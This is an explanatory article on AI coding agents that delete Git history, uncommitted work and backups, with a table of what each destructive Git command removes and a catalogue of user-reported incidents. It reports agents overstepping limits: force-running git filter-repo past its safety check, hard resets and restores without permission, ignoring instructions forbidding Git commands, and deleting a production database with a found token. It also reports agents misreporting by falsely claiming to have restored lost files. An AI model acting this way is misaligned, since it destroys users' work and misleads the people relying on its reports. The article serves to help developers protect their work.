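# AI agents that destroy version history and backups, and how to keep undo available

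## The copies that make undo possible

AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor edit files and run commands on a developer's own machine. The developer can reverse an agent's mistake only if an earlier copy of the work still exists, and agents sometimes delete that copy too. *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a first-hand account, describes a developer asking Claude Code to remove a file from the whole history of a project in Git, the standard program for recording versions of code. The agent made a backup branch inside the same repository, then ran `git filter-repo`, a tool that rewrites history, with `--force` to get past the tool's built-in safety check. The command rewrote every branch, including the backup, and cleared out the old data, reducing about 32 commits to seven. No other copy of the history existed, because the developer had never uploaded the project to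 GitHub.

The developer still recovered most of the files from a Claude Code session log, which nobody had set up as a backup. Claude Code writes a log of each session to a folder outside the repository, and the log contains the text of many files the agent read or wrote. The developer spent a few hours guiding the agent through rebuilding the project from it.

### What an agent can do from a shell

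An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model produces only text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, edit one or run a command. A separate program, the harness, carries out each request and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code, one such harness, as the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times before the task is finished, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files.

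Harnesses offer two kinds of tool for working with files. With a built-in tool, the harness's own code opens the file, so it can first check the path and save a copy of the old contents for undo. The shell tool passes a line of text to an ordinary command shell, after which the harness no longer handles the files itself.

The operating system decides what a program may touch based on the user account it runs under, and a program normally inherits the account of whatever started it. The harness runs under the developer's account, so the shell does too, as does every `git` or `rm` that the shell starts. Nothing in that chain marks a command as the agent's. Anthropic tells its users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

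Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a deletion that file permissions only partly blocked. In October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, from the root of the filesystem. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, which belong to a different account. The command did delete the files in Wolak's home directory, because his own account owned them. Permissions had protected system files, which anyone can reinstall, but they would not have protected a backup in the home directory.

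A sandbox can narrow these permissions. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a command, and any programs it starts, may read or change, as the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains. But many sessions run without one. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, one had no sandbox and three left it off by default. The other two had it on by default, but could ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it failed inside. A sandbox also does little to protect the files within its boundary, and these usually have to include the project because the agent needs to change it.

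Besides its file permissions, an agent can use the credentials on a developer's machine, such as SSH keys, cloud logins, and tokens that let a script act on a remote service. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the cloud host Railway, Abdelwahab describes an agent that found a Railway token on a customer's disk and used it to delete a production volume, the virtual disk that stored a live database. Nobody had asked it to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's servers handled the request like one from any deployment script.

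An agent's reach is everything it can alter or delete with the permissions and credentials available to it. Reach doesn't depend on the task, so an agent asked to fix a typo has the same reach as one asked to clean up storage if both run in the same account on the same machine. Reach can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. When a developer logs in to a cloud provider's command-line tool, this usually extends the reach of every agent that later runs in the same account on that machine.

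### Where an earlier state can survive

The copies nearest to the work are in the editor. JetBrains editors keep a project history independently of Git, and according to JetBrains' *Local History*, it includes changes that other programs make to the files. The history covers five working days by default, is stored on the same machine, and is lost when the user installs a new version of the editor. Other editors record less. In *Agent file edits do not create a Timeline/Local History entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a May 2026 version, a user reported that accepting an agent's edit added nothing to the file's timeline until the user pressed Ctrl+S. Cursor replied that this is expected, because the timeline depends on saves in the editor and some agent edits bypass them. Such an editor may therefore record the user's edits more completely than the agent's.

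Checkpoints exist to fill that gap. A checkpoint is a saved state made by the harness so that the user can return to an earlier point in the session. Claude Code creates one at each user prompt, keeps file copies for the latest 100, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic lists what they miss:

- changes that shell commands make to files, which is where most of the destructive commands are
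- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that a session can start
- databases, deployments and anything else on a remote system

Anthropic also tells users that checkpoints do not replace version control. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) found that rollback led to a full recovery in only one of 15 public reports of its use, though people are probably more likely to post about an undo that failed than one that worked.

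The Git repository on disk is another of these copies. Each commit in it records the state of the project's tracked files. Git stores states rather than changes, according to its official glossary, *gitglossary(7)*, so any surviving commit is enough to restore those files as they were. A branch is a line of development. In practice, it is a name that points to the newest commit on that line and moves forward as people add more, as Zulip's *Important Git terms* defines it. The backup branch in the opening case gave so little protection because it only added a second name for the existing commits and didn't copy them.

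Git's history leaves out file changes not yet recorded in a commit, files outside the repository, and files the user has told Git to ignore. Zhong and colleagues note that the ignored files are often sensitive or large. The history itself is stored in an ordinary folder called `.git`, which an agent can delete like any other. In one of their reports, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the top of a repository while trying to clear a build folder, destroying `.git` and at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else.

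A server copy is the version of the repository on a Git server such as GitHub. It is the most useful copy that many developers have, because it survives the loss of the laptop. It contains only what somebody has pushed (uploaded), so it lacks unpushed commits and all uncommitted work. Some hosts keep a further backup of their own, but this also lacks uncommitted work. For example, Replit, which hosts both the project and the agent, syncs its backup of Git history after each commit by the agent. A server copy is not automatically safe from the agent either, because the credential that uploads new commits can often force-push, which replaces a branch on the server even when this drops commits from it.

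A snapshot is a saved state of a filesystem, disk or database at one moment, often stored beside the original. Filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots quickly, and a filesystem snapshot includes the uncommitted and ignored files that Git leaves out. Zhong and colleagues point out that snapshots of part of a filesystem cover only the paths somebody chose in advance, and that they mix the agent's changes with everybody else's, so rolling back a whole filesystem may discard the user's own later work. Snapshots stored on the same disk as the original are also lost if that disk is lost.

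Databases need their own snapshots because live data is rarely in Git and harness checkpoints do not cover it. A snapshot holds the records as they were when the host or the administrator took it, so it lacks anything written since. Where it is stored matters as much as how recent it is. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder of PocketOS, the startup that was the customer in the Railway case, said the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

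A backup is a separate copy of data, kept so that the data can be restored after loss. It might be on another machine, in another account or with another company. It contains whatever somebody thought to include, as of the last time the backup ran. Each copy is kept for a set time, called the retention period, after which it may be deleted. Services that people use for other reasons can do the same job. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude warned that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were restored through Dropbox.

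### Having a copy and keeping it from the agent

The number of copies in that inventory is a misleading measure of safety, even if there are four or five, because the agent may be able to delete them all. Protection against deletion also doesn't guarantee that a copy exists.

Sometimes there is no copy to restore. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television competition, from a production server. The program director blamed a failed backup system, and the season had to be recut from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. Either way, stricter limits on who could delete backups would not have saved the edit, because there was no working backup to protect.

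In the opposite failure, a copy exists, but the same action destroys both it and the original. The cases below differ in what survived elsewhere.

| Case | What went together | What remained elsewhere | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git history rewrite | The main branch and the backup branch | Session logs, in another folder | Most of the files, after hours of rebuilding |
| PocketOS | The live database and, as far as the customer could see, its backups | Off-site disaster backups that Railway keeps for itself | All the data, after Railway stepped in |
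| William Baude's course files | The syllabus and a year of notes | Copies at Dropbox | The files |

A copy that survived one accident may have survived by luck, not because it was protected. The session logs survived because `git filter-repo` works on a repository and the logs were not in one. They were still in the developer's home directory, where the agent could easily reach them, and a deletion like the one on Wolak's machine would have removed them too.

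Several copies under one credential should count as roughly one copy. Editor history, checkpoints, session logs and the local `.git` folder normally all belong to the same user account, so one bad command can remove them all. Deleting filesystem snapshots often takes administrator rights, which protects them from the agent on some machines, but not where the agent can use `sudo`, the command for acting as administrator, without a password.

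Four terms describe ways of keeping a copy from being deleted, and they promise different things.

- A soft delete is a deletion that takes effect only after a waiting period in which somebody can cancel it. It helps only where it applies. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted at once. Railway has since added the same delay there.
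- An immutable backup is one that nobody can change or delete before a set date. "Nobody" includes the owner, which makes mistakes in setting it up expensive.
- An append-only backup is a store to which a client may add backups but from which it may not remove them. Some other credential usually can remove them, because old backups have to go eventually, so the protection depends on where that other credential is.
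- An out-of-reach backup is one that no credential available to the agent can delete.

Only the last of these depends on the agent's situation, so it can stop being true without any change to the backup. Suppose a company keeps its backups in a separate cloud account, and the agent can't reach them because the laptop it runs on has no login for that account. If an engineer then signs in to the account from the same laptop to check on a restore, and the login can delete backups, the agent can delete them too until the login expires or somebody removes it.

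## What each destructive Git command removes

Git keeps most of what people delete with it, usually for several weeks. But a few commands destroy work immediately, and some of those look routine. Whether the work can be recovered depends mostly on whether Git had stored a copy before the command ran.

### How Git stores work

Git stores files and history as objects in the `.git` folder. According to Git's description of its data model, a blob contains one file's contents, a tree lists the files in a directory with the blob for each, and a commit points to the tree for the whole project and to the commit before it. Git computes each object's ID from its contents and never changes an object after creating it, so no command can edit a commit. Even `git commit --amend` writes a new commit and leaves the old one in place.

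People find commits through references, which are names such as branches and tags. The reference `HEAD` points to what the user is working on now, normally a branch. Moving or deleting a branch affects only the name, and the commits stay in `.git`.

Git has a copy of uncommitted work only if it has been staged. Running `git add` on a file immediately copies its contents into a blob and records that blob in the index, or staging area, which lists what will go into the next commit. An unstaged edit exists only in the file itself, so if a command overwrites the file, Git cannot restore the edit.

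`git stash` saves uncommitted changes as a commit that belongs to no branch, then returns the files to their last committed state. By default it leaves out untracked files, which nobody has added to Git. `refs/stash` points to the latest stash, but Git records older ones only in the reflog of that ref.

A reflog is a local record of where a reference has pointed. Git adds an entry whenever a branch or `HEAD` moves, so you can still look up the ID of a commit that a branch no longer contains. Pushing and cloning don't copy reflogs.

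### How long discarded objects last

Git's garbage collection cleans up stored data, deleting only unreachable objects. According to the manual for `git gc`, the traditional clean-up command, an object is reachable if it is in the index or if a branch, a tag, another reference or a reflog entry leads to it.

According to Git's manual, a reflog entry lasts 90 days by default, or 30 days if its commit is no longer part of the branch. The 30-day period is the one that matters for undo, because it covers commits that a reset, an amend or a rebase has dropped. `git gc` deletes objects that no reference or reflog entry leads to if they are more than two weeks old.

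Those two weeks start when Git last wrote the object to disk, not when the object became unreachable. Git can therefore delete a month-old stash in the first clean-up after someone drops it.

All these periods are minimum ages, and reaching them does not itself trigger removal. Many Git commands start maintenance in the background, but it acts only when there is enough to clean up. For example, under Git's current settings, automatic maintenance removes expired entries from the `HEAD` reflog only when there are at least 100 of them.

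Git 2.54, released in April 2026, changed the default maintenance method to geometric repacking, as GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) explains. The Git developer Patrick Steinhardt (2025), in *builtin/maintenance: introduce "geometric" strategy*, acknowledged that this keeps unreachable objects "for far longer" than the old method. Git stores many objects together in files called packs, and the new method merges small packs without checking which objects are reachable. Git does that check only when it would merge every pack, and it then moves the unreachable objects into a separate pack. A later full repack can delete them if they are old enough.

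So a discarded commit may well survive for months in a small repository. It is unwise to rely on this, because anyone, including an agent asked to free up disk space, can run `git gc` by hand, and the two-week limit then applies again.

### A repository to test the commands on

Take a project with one branch, `main`. The server has everything up to a commit P. The laptop has three more commits that nobody has pushed, A, B and C, with C the newest. There is also one stash, and four files are in different states:

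- `report.py` is a new file that somebody has staged but not committed.
- `app.py` is an older file with an unstaged edit. Commits A, B and C did not change it.
- `notes.md` is untracked.
- `.env` contains passwords, and the user has told Git to ignore it.

Each row of the table starts from this same repository. "Kept" means the work is still available in the usual way. "Reflog" means the branch no longer contains the work, but it can still be found through a reflog, by default for at least 30 days. "Object only" means Git still stores the work but nothing leads to it, and Git may delete it once it is two weeks old. "Lost" means the local repository has no copy.

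| Command | A, B, C | Stash | `report.py` (staged) | `app.py` edit (unstaged) | `notes.md` (untracked) | `.env` (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard origin/main` | Reflog | Kept | Object only | Lost | Kept, with rare exceptions | Kept, with rare exceptions |
| `git reset --keep origin/main` | Reflog | Kept | Kept, but no longer staged | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `git restore .` or `git checkout -- .` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
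| `git checkout -f` | Kept | Kept | Object only | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| `git clean -fd` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| `git clean -fdx` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| `git stash drop` | Kept | Object only | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `git branch -D main`, from another branch | Reflog of `HEAD` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `git commit --amend` | A and B kept, old C in reflog | Kept | Kept, inside the new C | Kept | Kept | Kept |
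| `git rebase -i --autostash`, dropping B | A kept, B and old C in reflog | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `git filter-repo --force` | Rewritten, replaced originals lost | Depends on version | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| `git push --force` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`, then `git gc --prune=now` | Kept | Kept, but may vanish from the list | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
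| `rm -rf .git` | Lost | Lost | File kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The table omits pushed commits because every command except a push leaves them on the server. The two rows in which nearly everything survives are misleading on their own, because a force-push does its damage on the server and expiring the reflog destroys whatever earlier commands had left as "reflog" or "object only".

### Hard reset and its safer variant

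`git reset --hard origin/main` moves `main` back to P, the server's last known position, and makes the tracked files match. In *Documentation: suggest "reset --keep" more often*, the Git developer Jonathan Nieder (2010) pointed out that the command both moves the branch and erases uncommitted changes, so someone who only wants to move the branch loses those changes too.

In the example, Git can restore commits A, B and C but not the edit to `app.py`, even though losing three commits looks worse than losing an edit that may be only a few lines. The commits disappear from the branch, but the reflog still leads to C, and C leads to the other two. Git also saves the branch's old position as `ORIG_HEAD` until another command replaces it.

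`git reset --hard` also deletes `report.py` from the disk. The file is new, but staging it made it tracked, and according to Git's manual for `reset`, `--hard` removes tracked files that the target commit does not contain. The blob that `git add` created survives for a while, but without the file name, because a blob stores only contents. Any edits made after staging are lost.

Git can't recover the uncommitted changes to `app.py`, but it may be able to recover those to `report.py`. Adam Johnson's *Git: avoid reset --hard, use reset --keep instead* (2024) takes the common view that Git offers no way to recover any uncommitted changes, which is too pessimistic.

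Untracked and ignored files normally survive a hard reset, but Git may overwrite an untracked file if the target commit has a file at the same path.

`git reset --keep origin/main` also moves the branch, leaving A, B and C only in the reflog, but it preserves uncommitted edits. The edit to `app.py` stays, and `report.py` stays on disk but is no longer staged. If one of the three dropped commits had changed `app.py`, Git would have stopped with an error and changed nothing, because it could not both restore the older file and keep the edit.

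Two details of `--keep` can still catch people out:

- It empties the staging area. If a file had one version staged and a newer one on disk, the newer one stays and the staged one becomes an unreachable blob.
- `report.py` is now untracked, so a `git clean` straight afterwards would delete it.

`git reset --merge` keeps unstaged edits but discards staged ones, so it would remove `report.py`.

Conrad Irwin's *git aliae so that you never lose work (part 2)* concludes that there is no longer any reason to use `--hard`. That goes a bit far, since sometimes the user wants to discard uncommitted edits, and `--keep` won't do that. In those cases, `git stash --include-untracked` is a better choice. It clears the edits as a hard reset would, removes untracked files too, and keeps a copy of both.

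Most resets that only move a branch could use `--keep`, which Git has had since version 1.7.1 in 2010. Nieder proposed in 2011 that the manual's examples of removing commits use it, but they still use `--hard`. One is headed "Undo commits permanently", although the commits remain in the reflog.

### Checkout, restore and clean

`git restore app.py` and the older `git checkout -- app.py` replace the file on disk with the version in the index. With a dot instead of a file name, they do this for every tracked file in the current folder. Git doesn't ask for confirmation or save a copy first. In the example, only the edit to `app.py` is lost, because `report.py` on disk already matches its staged copy.

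These commands are easy to find. Baeldung's guide to recovering stashes shows ordinary `git status` output, which lists each edited file under a hint to use `git restore` to discard the changes. The hint is accurate but has no warning that the discarded edit has no other copy.

`git checkout` is confusing because it does several jobs. It refuses to switch branches if that would overwrite an edit to a tracked file, but when given a file name, it overwrites the file without checking for edits. With `-f`, it discards both staged and unstaged edits, much like a hard reset. Irwin lost hours of code to `git checkout -f` and then wrote a replacement that first copies the tracked files into Git's object store.

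Switching branches can also destroy an ignored file. If another branch contains a committed `.env`, switching to it replaces the local `.env` without warning, because Git by default treats ignored files as safe to overwrite.

`git clean` deletes untracked files and by default requires the `-f` flag. Adding `-d` also deletes untracked folders, and adding `-x` also deletes ignored files. In the example, `git clean -fd` deletes `notes.md` but not `.env`, while `git clean -fdx` deletes both.

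With `-x`, `git clean` also deletes ignored files. The option exists because these are mostly build products that anyone can regenerate, but they often include passwords and local databases too. Git can't restore files it never stored, because it has no blob or reflog entry for them. Running the command with `-n` instead of `-f` lists what it would delete.

### Stashes and branches

`git stash drop` deletes one stash and `git stash clear` deletes them all. Neither command changes the project's files, so the loss is easy to miss. Removing a stash also removes its reflog entry, so users cannot recover it through what Git's manual calls the "normal safety mechanisms".

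The commit that held the stash is still in `.git`, though, as an unreachable object, and Git can list such objects. Dropping a stash also prints its ID in the terminal, as the output in Baeldung's guide shows, so an agent's session log may contain the ID needed to recover it. `git stash pop`, which applies a stash and then drops it, prints the ID too, but `git stash clear` prints nothing.

`git branch -D` deletes a branch even if no other branch contains its commits, while `-d` refuses in that case. Git won't delete the current branch, so in the example an agent would first have to switch to another one. The switch leaves the uncommitted files in place. Deleting `main` then removes the branch's name and its reflog. A, B and C can still be found through the reflog of `HEAD`, which recorded the switch away from C.

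The `HEAD` reflog can help recover a deleted branch only if `HEAD` was ever on that branch. If a script created the branch and nobody checked it out, the `HEAD` reflog has no entry for it. Deleting the branch then makes its commits unreachable unless another reference leads to them. Git does print the ID of the branch's last commit when it deletes the branch.

### Amending, rebasing and rewriting history

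`git commit --amend` replaces the newest commit. In the example, it writes a new C, and the old one remains in the reflog. No content is lost, but the new C includes `report.py` because an amend adds any changes somebody has staged. An agent that only meant to fix a typo in the commit message may add half-finished work to the commit.

A rebase copies a series of commits onto a new starting point, and can drop or combine some of them. Here too the originals stay in the reflog. Git refuses to start a rebase while tracked files have uncommitted changes, so in the example a plain `git rebase` fails and changes nothing. To get past the error, an agent may commit or stash the changes, which keeps a copy, or it may run `git restore .`, which loses the edit to `app.py`. The `--autostash` option avoids the error by setting the changes aside and putting them back afterwards.

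A newer command, `git history`, can rewrite an earlier commit without a full rebase. The first version, in Git 2.54, could change a commit's message or split a commit in two, and GitHub describes it as experimental. Git 2.56, announced on September 28, 2026 (Elijah Newren, *Highlights from Git 2.56*, 2026), added a way to remove a commit, according to Git's release notes. *This Week in Source Control* (Andrew Nesbitt, 2026) reports that a preview of version 2.98 can also combine several commits into one.

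When `git history` changes a commit's message or splits it, it also updates the other branches built on that commit, so a backup branch made beforehand doesn't preserve the originals. If somebody creates a branch named `backup` at C and then rewords A, Git moves both `main` and `backup` to the new commits, leaving the originals only in the reflogs.

`git filter-repo`, a program separate from Git, rewrites the whole history, usually to remove a large file or a password. It then runs a hard reset, expires every reflog and immediately deletes unreachable objects. A built-in check normally stops it from running on anything but a fresh clone, but `--force` turns that check off.

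In the example, the project keeps rewritten versions of any commits that the filter changed, but the local originals are gone. The edit to `app.py` and the staged `report.py` are gone too, and this time the clean-up removes the blob as well. Only `notes.md` and `.env` are sure to be unchanged. The clean-up is deliberately thorough because a password left in the reflog would still be in the repository. Git's older tool for the job, `git filter-branch`, is less drastic because it saves the original branches under `refs/original/`.

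### Force-pushes

Git normally accepts a push to a branch only if the server's current commit is an ancestor of the new one, so a push can't remove commits from the branch. `git push --force` turns this check off.

Suppose a colleague has pushed a commit D on top of P, and the laptop has not fetched it. An ordinary push of A, B and C fails. A push with `--force` succeeds and removes D from the server's `main`. The laptop never had D, so its reflog can't recover it. The colleague probably still has a copy. The server may also keep D for a while as an unreachable object, but a plain Git server keeps no reflog by default, so somebody would have to know D's ID to retrieve it.

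With `--force-with-lease`, Git forces the push only if the server's branch still matches `origin/main`, the laptop's local record of where that branch was when the laptop last contacted the server. In the example, `origin/main` is at P and the server is at D, so the push fails and D is safe.

This protection fails if anything updates the record first. Some editors run `git fetch` in the background, which downloads D and moves `origin/main` to it. The condition then holds even though nobody has looked at D, and the push removes D from the remote branch. Git's manual for `push` describes the protection as "trivially defeated" in this situation. An agent can cause the same failure by running `git fetch` after the first refusal and then trying again. The fetch does save D on the laptop, where the reflog of `origin/main` still leads to it.

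The manual offers three ways to close this gap. One is to push through a second remote, which is another name for the same server with its own record. A background `git fetch origin` doesn't update that record, but `git fetch --all` does. Another is to state the exact commit that the push may replace, as in `--force-with-lease=main:<commit>`. The third is to add `--force-if-includes`, which makes Git check the local branch's reflog for signs that the user has taken the server's latest commits into account. That option has no effect without `--force-with-lease`, or if the user has named the exact commit.

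A push can remove commits from a server without the word "force" appearing in it:

- A plus sign before the branch name, as in `git push origin +main`, has the same effect as `--force` for that branch.
- `git push origin --delete <branch>` removes a branch outright. Git's safety rules cover updates to a branch but not deletions, so this works unless the server's settings forbid it.
- `git push --mirror` makes the server match the laptop, which includes deleting every branch on the server that the laptop has no local branch for. A repository with the setting `remote.<name>.mirror` does this on a plain `git push`.

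Plain `--force` applies to everything in the push, so it can affect more than one branch. An administrator can set up the server to refuse all of these forms of force push.

### Expiring the reflog and deleting `.git`

`git reflog expire --expire=now --all` empties the reflogs, and `git gc --prune=now` then deletes unreachable objects whatever their age. People run both commands to shrink a repository or to finish removing a password.

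This seems harmless on the example repository as it stands. A, B and C are still on `main`, and the index still references `report.py`. The stash survives because `refs/stash` points to it, although `git stash list` may stop showing it because it reads the reflog. If there were several stashes, all but the newest would be lost.

By contrast, running the two clean-up commands after a hard reset deletes commits A, B and C, which were off the branch but still in the reflog, and the blob from `report.py`, which was still in storage. An agent that resets a branch and then tidies the repository therefore makes a recoverable loss permanent, even though neither step looks unusual.

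Unlike a hard reset, `rm -rf .git` leaves every project file as it is, including the edit to `app.py`, and deletes the `.git` folder. Dylan Simon's *The Structure of Git* shows that a new `.git` folder already contains `HEAD`, settings, hooks, objects and references. Git later adds the index and the reflogs. People rely on the reflog to find lost commits, but this command deletes it along with the commits.

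In the example, the server still has everything up to P. The files on disk still contain the combined result of A, B and C, so someone could clone the project again, copy the files over and commit them as one change. The separate steps would be lost, along with the commit messages, the stash and anything that A added and C removed. If an agent deletes the project folder and clones it again to fix a problem with the repository, the current files are lost too, and only the pushed commits come back.

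### Worktrees share one repository

A worktree is an extra working folder attached to a repository. Developers use worktrees so several agents can work on a project at once without overwriting each other's files. Clove, a tool Nesbitt describes, sets one up for a coding agent in about a second.

Each worktree has its own files, index and `HEAD` with a reflog, but all worktrees share the repository's objects, branches and stashes. If an agent runs `git stash clear` in its own worktree, it also deletes the stashes of the developer and every other agent. Deleting the `.git` folder in the main worktree removes the history for every worktree. In the extra worktrees, `.git` is only a small file that points to the main folder, so deleting it does little damage.

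According to Git's manual for `gc`, `--prune=now` can also corrupt the repository if another process is writing to it. Such concurrent writes are quite likely when several agents commit from different worktrees.

Removing a worktree after an agent has finished can also lose work. Without `--force`, `git worktree remove` refuses to delete a folder that contains untracked files or edits to tracked ones. It does not check for ignored files, so it deletes an ignored `.env` without warning. It also deletes the worktree's `HEAD` reflog. Running `git branch -D` on the agent's branch then deletes that branch's reflog too. If nothing else leads to the agent's unmerged commits, the reflog no longer protects them for the usual 30 days, and the next `git gc` can delete any that are more than two weeks old.

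## Reported losses of repository history and unsaved work

Nearly everything known about these losses comes from the people who suffered them. They post on Claude Code's GitHub issue tracker, the Cursor and OpenAI forums, or their own blogs, often before they have worked out what happened. Zhong and colleagues collected many of these posts and summarized each in a line. Even users who include detailed logs can blame the wrong program.

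### A report that blamed the wrong program

At the end of March 2026, mthwsjc_ (2026) shared issue 40710 from the Claude Code tracker on the programmers' forum Hacker News, under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*. According to the issue, Claude Code was hard-resetting a project to the server's version every ten minutes, wiping out uncommitted edits each time. The evidence looked strong. The reflog showed the resets, and a separate worktree was unaffected. Checks every 0.1 seconds found no `git` process running, which seemed to place the fault inside Claude Code.

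A Claude Code maintainer replied about three hours later that the program has no code that starts this command, and guessed that the user had set up a repeating task. A blog post from March 30, *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, treated the bug as real and speculated about whether Anthropic had shipped it by oversight or on purpose. Both explanations were wrong. The reporter eventually traced the resets to his own tool, which he was testing on the same machine. Zhang explains in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* that the tool's configuration pointed at the folder where Claude Code was working, and that the tool hard-reset that folder each time it polled.

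The cause may have been hard to spot because a `git` command can start and finish between two checks a tenth of a second apart. Zhang thinks it was partly because the tool used GitPython, a programming library, instead of starting the `git` program, but that is probably not the reason, since GitPython itself runs `git` for a reset. A wrapper around `git` that logged every call would have been a better way to find the cause.

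The resets in the reflog were real, but a reflog entry records only when a reference moved and what kind of command moved it, not which program ran the command. Blaming an agent calls for finding the same command in its session log at the same time. Without that, the cause could also be the harness, an automatic script, or something unrelated.

In *Undo changes deleted entire repo*, an August 2025 post on Cursor's forum, a user clicked Undo on a suggested change and the whole repository folder disappeared. No model had issued a command, so this was a fault in the editor. The user rescued part of the work through a terminal that was still open in the deleted folder. Another user on the forum lost a repository and everything else in its parent folder, twice, in August 2026. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, that user asks whether the agent, the editor or macOS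 did it. The post is decent evidence that the files vanished, but hardly any evidence that an agent deleted them.

### Uncommitted work

Most of the better-documented cases involve uncommitted work, and in many of them the agent was tidying up. According to *Cursor use Git to revert your work w/o confirmation*, a Cursor user who had been building a feature since Friday night asked the agent to undo an idea they had tried and abandoned. The agent ran `git restore .`, which reverts every tracked file in the folder. This erased three days of work along with the abandoned idea, including edits the user had made in another editor. The user had not committed any of it because the feature wasn't finished, and did not report recovering it. Cursor's auto-run setting, which lets the agent run commands without asking, was on.

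In November 2025, a Cursor user asked an agent for a switch to turn off commits to GitHub. The user had told the agent more than once to explain its plan and get permission before changing anything. It edited several files anyway, then tried to undo its edits with `git checkout HEAD --`, which discards all uncommitted changes to the named files, including any made by the user. Cursor's staff escalated the complaint. How much the user lost is unclear, because *Bug Report* (2025) lists "loss of uncommitted work" in one place and "potentially uncommitted work" in another.

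In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, the user pasted a list of changed files and told the agent not to commit some of them. The agent could have left those files alone, but it ran `git restore` on them, which deleted several new bibliography entries. The user could not find the entries in Git or in Cursor's history. This case is better supported than most because a staff member looked at the screenshot, confirmed that the agent had run the command and called it a known issue.

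Codex users report the same behavior. An October 2025 post, *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, says that whenever anyone edits files while Codex is working, Codex restores them to the previous commit as "clean up". The post has no logs, but two issues on the Codex tracker are consistent with its claim. In issue 8213, Codex discarded a user's unrelated edits with `git restore` so that its pull request, a proposal to merge changes, would be "clean". In issue 1736, several users report losing manual edits when Codex ran resets, checkouts and `rm`.

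Hard resets account for many of the other losses. A Cursor user who was helping a colleague with a Git problem asked only for the right syntax. The agent gave the `git fetch` command the user needed, then ran `git reset --hard origin/main` on the user's own project, erasing hours of uncommitted work. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, the user recalls once writing something like "Do not run destructive commands" in a settings box that a later version of Cursor had removed. Cursor's timeline still had earlier versions of each file, and the user recovered everything in 30 minutes.

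In July 2026, another Cursor user gave the agent a large refactoring of a Java program and told it not to stop until every item was done. The agent started several subagents in one working folder, and they overwrote each other's edits. The attempted repair wiped out uncommitted features and a set of project rules that had never been committed. The agent began rewriting the lost work without asking. *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* includes users' reports of a hard reset and something like `git clean`, but not the exact commands. Cursor's staff accepted the account and blamed auto-run combined with subagents sharing one folder. They suggested the timeline and Windows' own file history as the best hopes for recovery, but the thread doesn't record whether either worked.

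The cases in the table come from Zhong and colleagues, whose short summaries usually leave out whether the user got anything back.

| Agent and report | Command | Reported loss | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, issue 7232 | `git reset --hard` and `git checkout` | Hours of work | The agent had assured the user that the operations were safe |
| Claude Code, issue 33850 | `git reset --hard origin/main` | Two days of uncommitted infrastructure code | Several instances were running, and this one reset the main working folder |
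| Claude Code, issue 34746 | `git reset --hard` | Three files, described as untracked or staged | The agent neither checked for such files nor warned about them |
| Claude Code, issue 34784 | `git commit` and several checkouts | A day's uncommitted work | The user had asked for a test |
| Codex, post on Reddit | `git reset` | Six hours of refactoring | The project's instructions prohibited Git commands |
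| Codex, post on Reddit | `git restore .` | Hours of work | The agent did not ask for confirmation |
| Gemini CLI, issue 22010 | `git clean` and `git reset --hard` | 11.5 hours of work | The agent acted on its own initiative |
| Gemini CLI, issue 22649 | `git checkout` | All uncommitted work | The agent had first made code changes that nobody had authorized |

The three files lost in issue 34746 may have been recoverable. A hard reset normally leaves untracked files alone, so these were probably staged, and their contents may still have been in `.git`. Most of the other losses probably could not have been recovered through Git unless the user had staged the edits.

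The collection ends in March 2026, but reports continued. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa counted three more on the official tracker between April 25 and May 8, from users with nothing obvious in common.

An agent's account of the damage is unreliable. In issue 4969 on the Codex tracker, the agent deleted uncommitted files twice, then falsely claimed to have restored them from Git. Git could not have restored those files if nobody had staged or committed them. A Claude Code user who had asked for help restructuring commits lost every unstaged file. The agent brought back old versions and presented them as recovered work, then deleted everything again.

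The largest loss in this group, and one of the hardest to check, is reported in *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*. In July 2026, a user gave Codex a link to the public repository of a personal project that was almost a year old, warned that the code there was months out of date, and asked whether Codex could use it. By the user's account, Codex copied the old repository over the local folder, even though the user had chosen a mode that was supposed to ask before potentially unsafe actions. The reflog, the stash list, `git fsck`, editor history and a search of the disk turned up nothing useful, and there was no backup.

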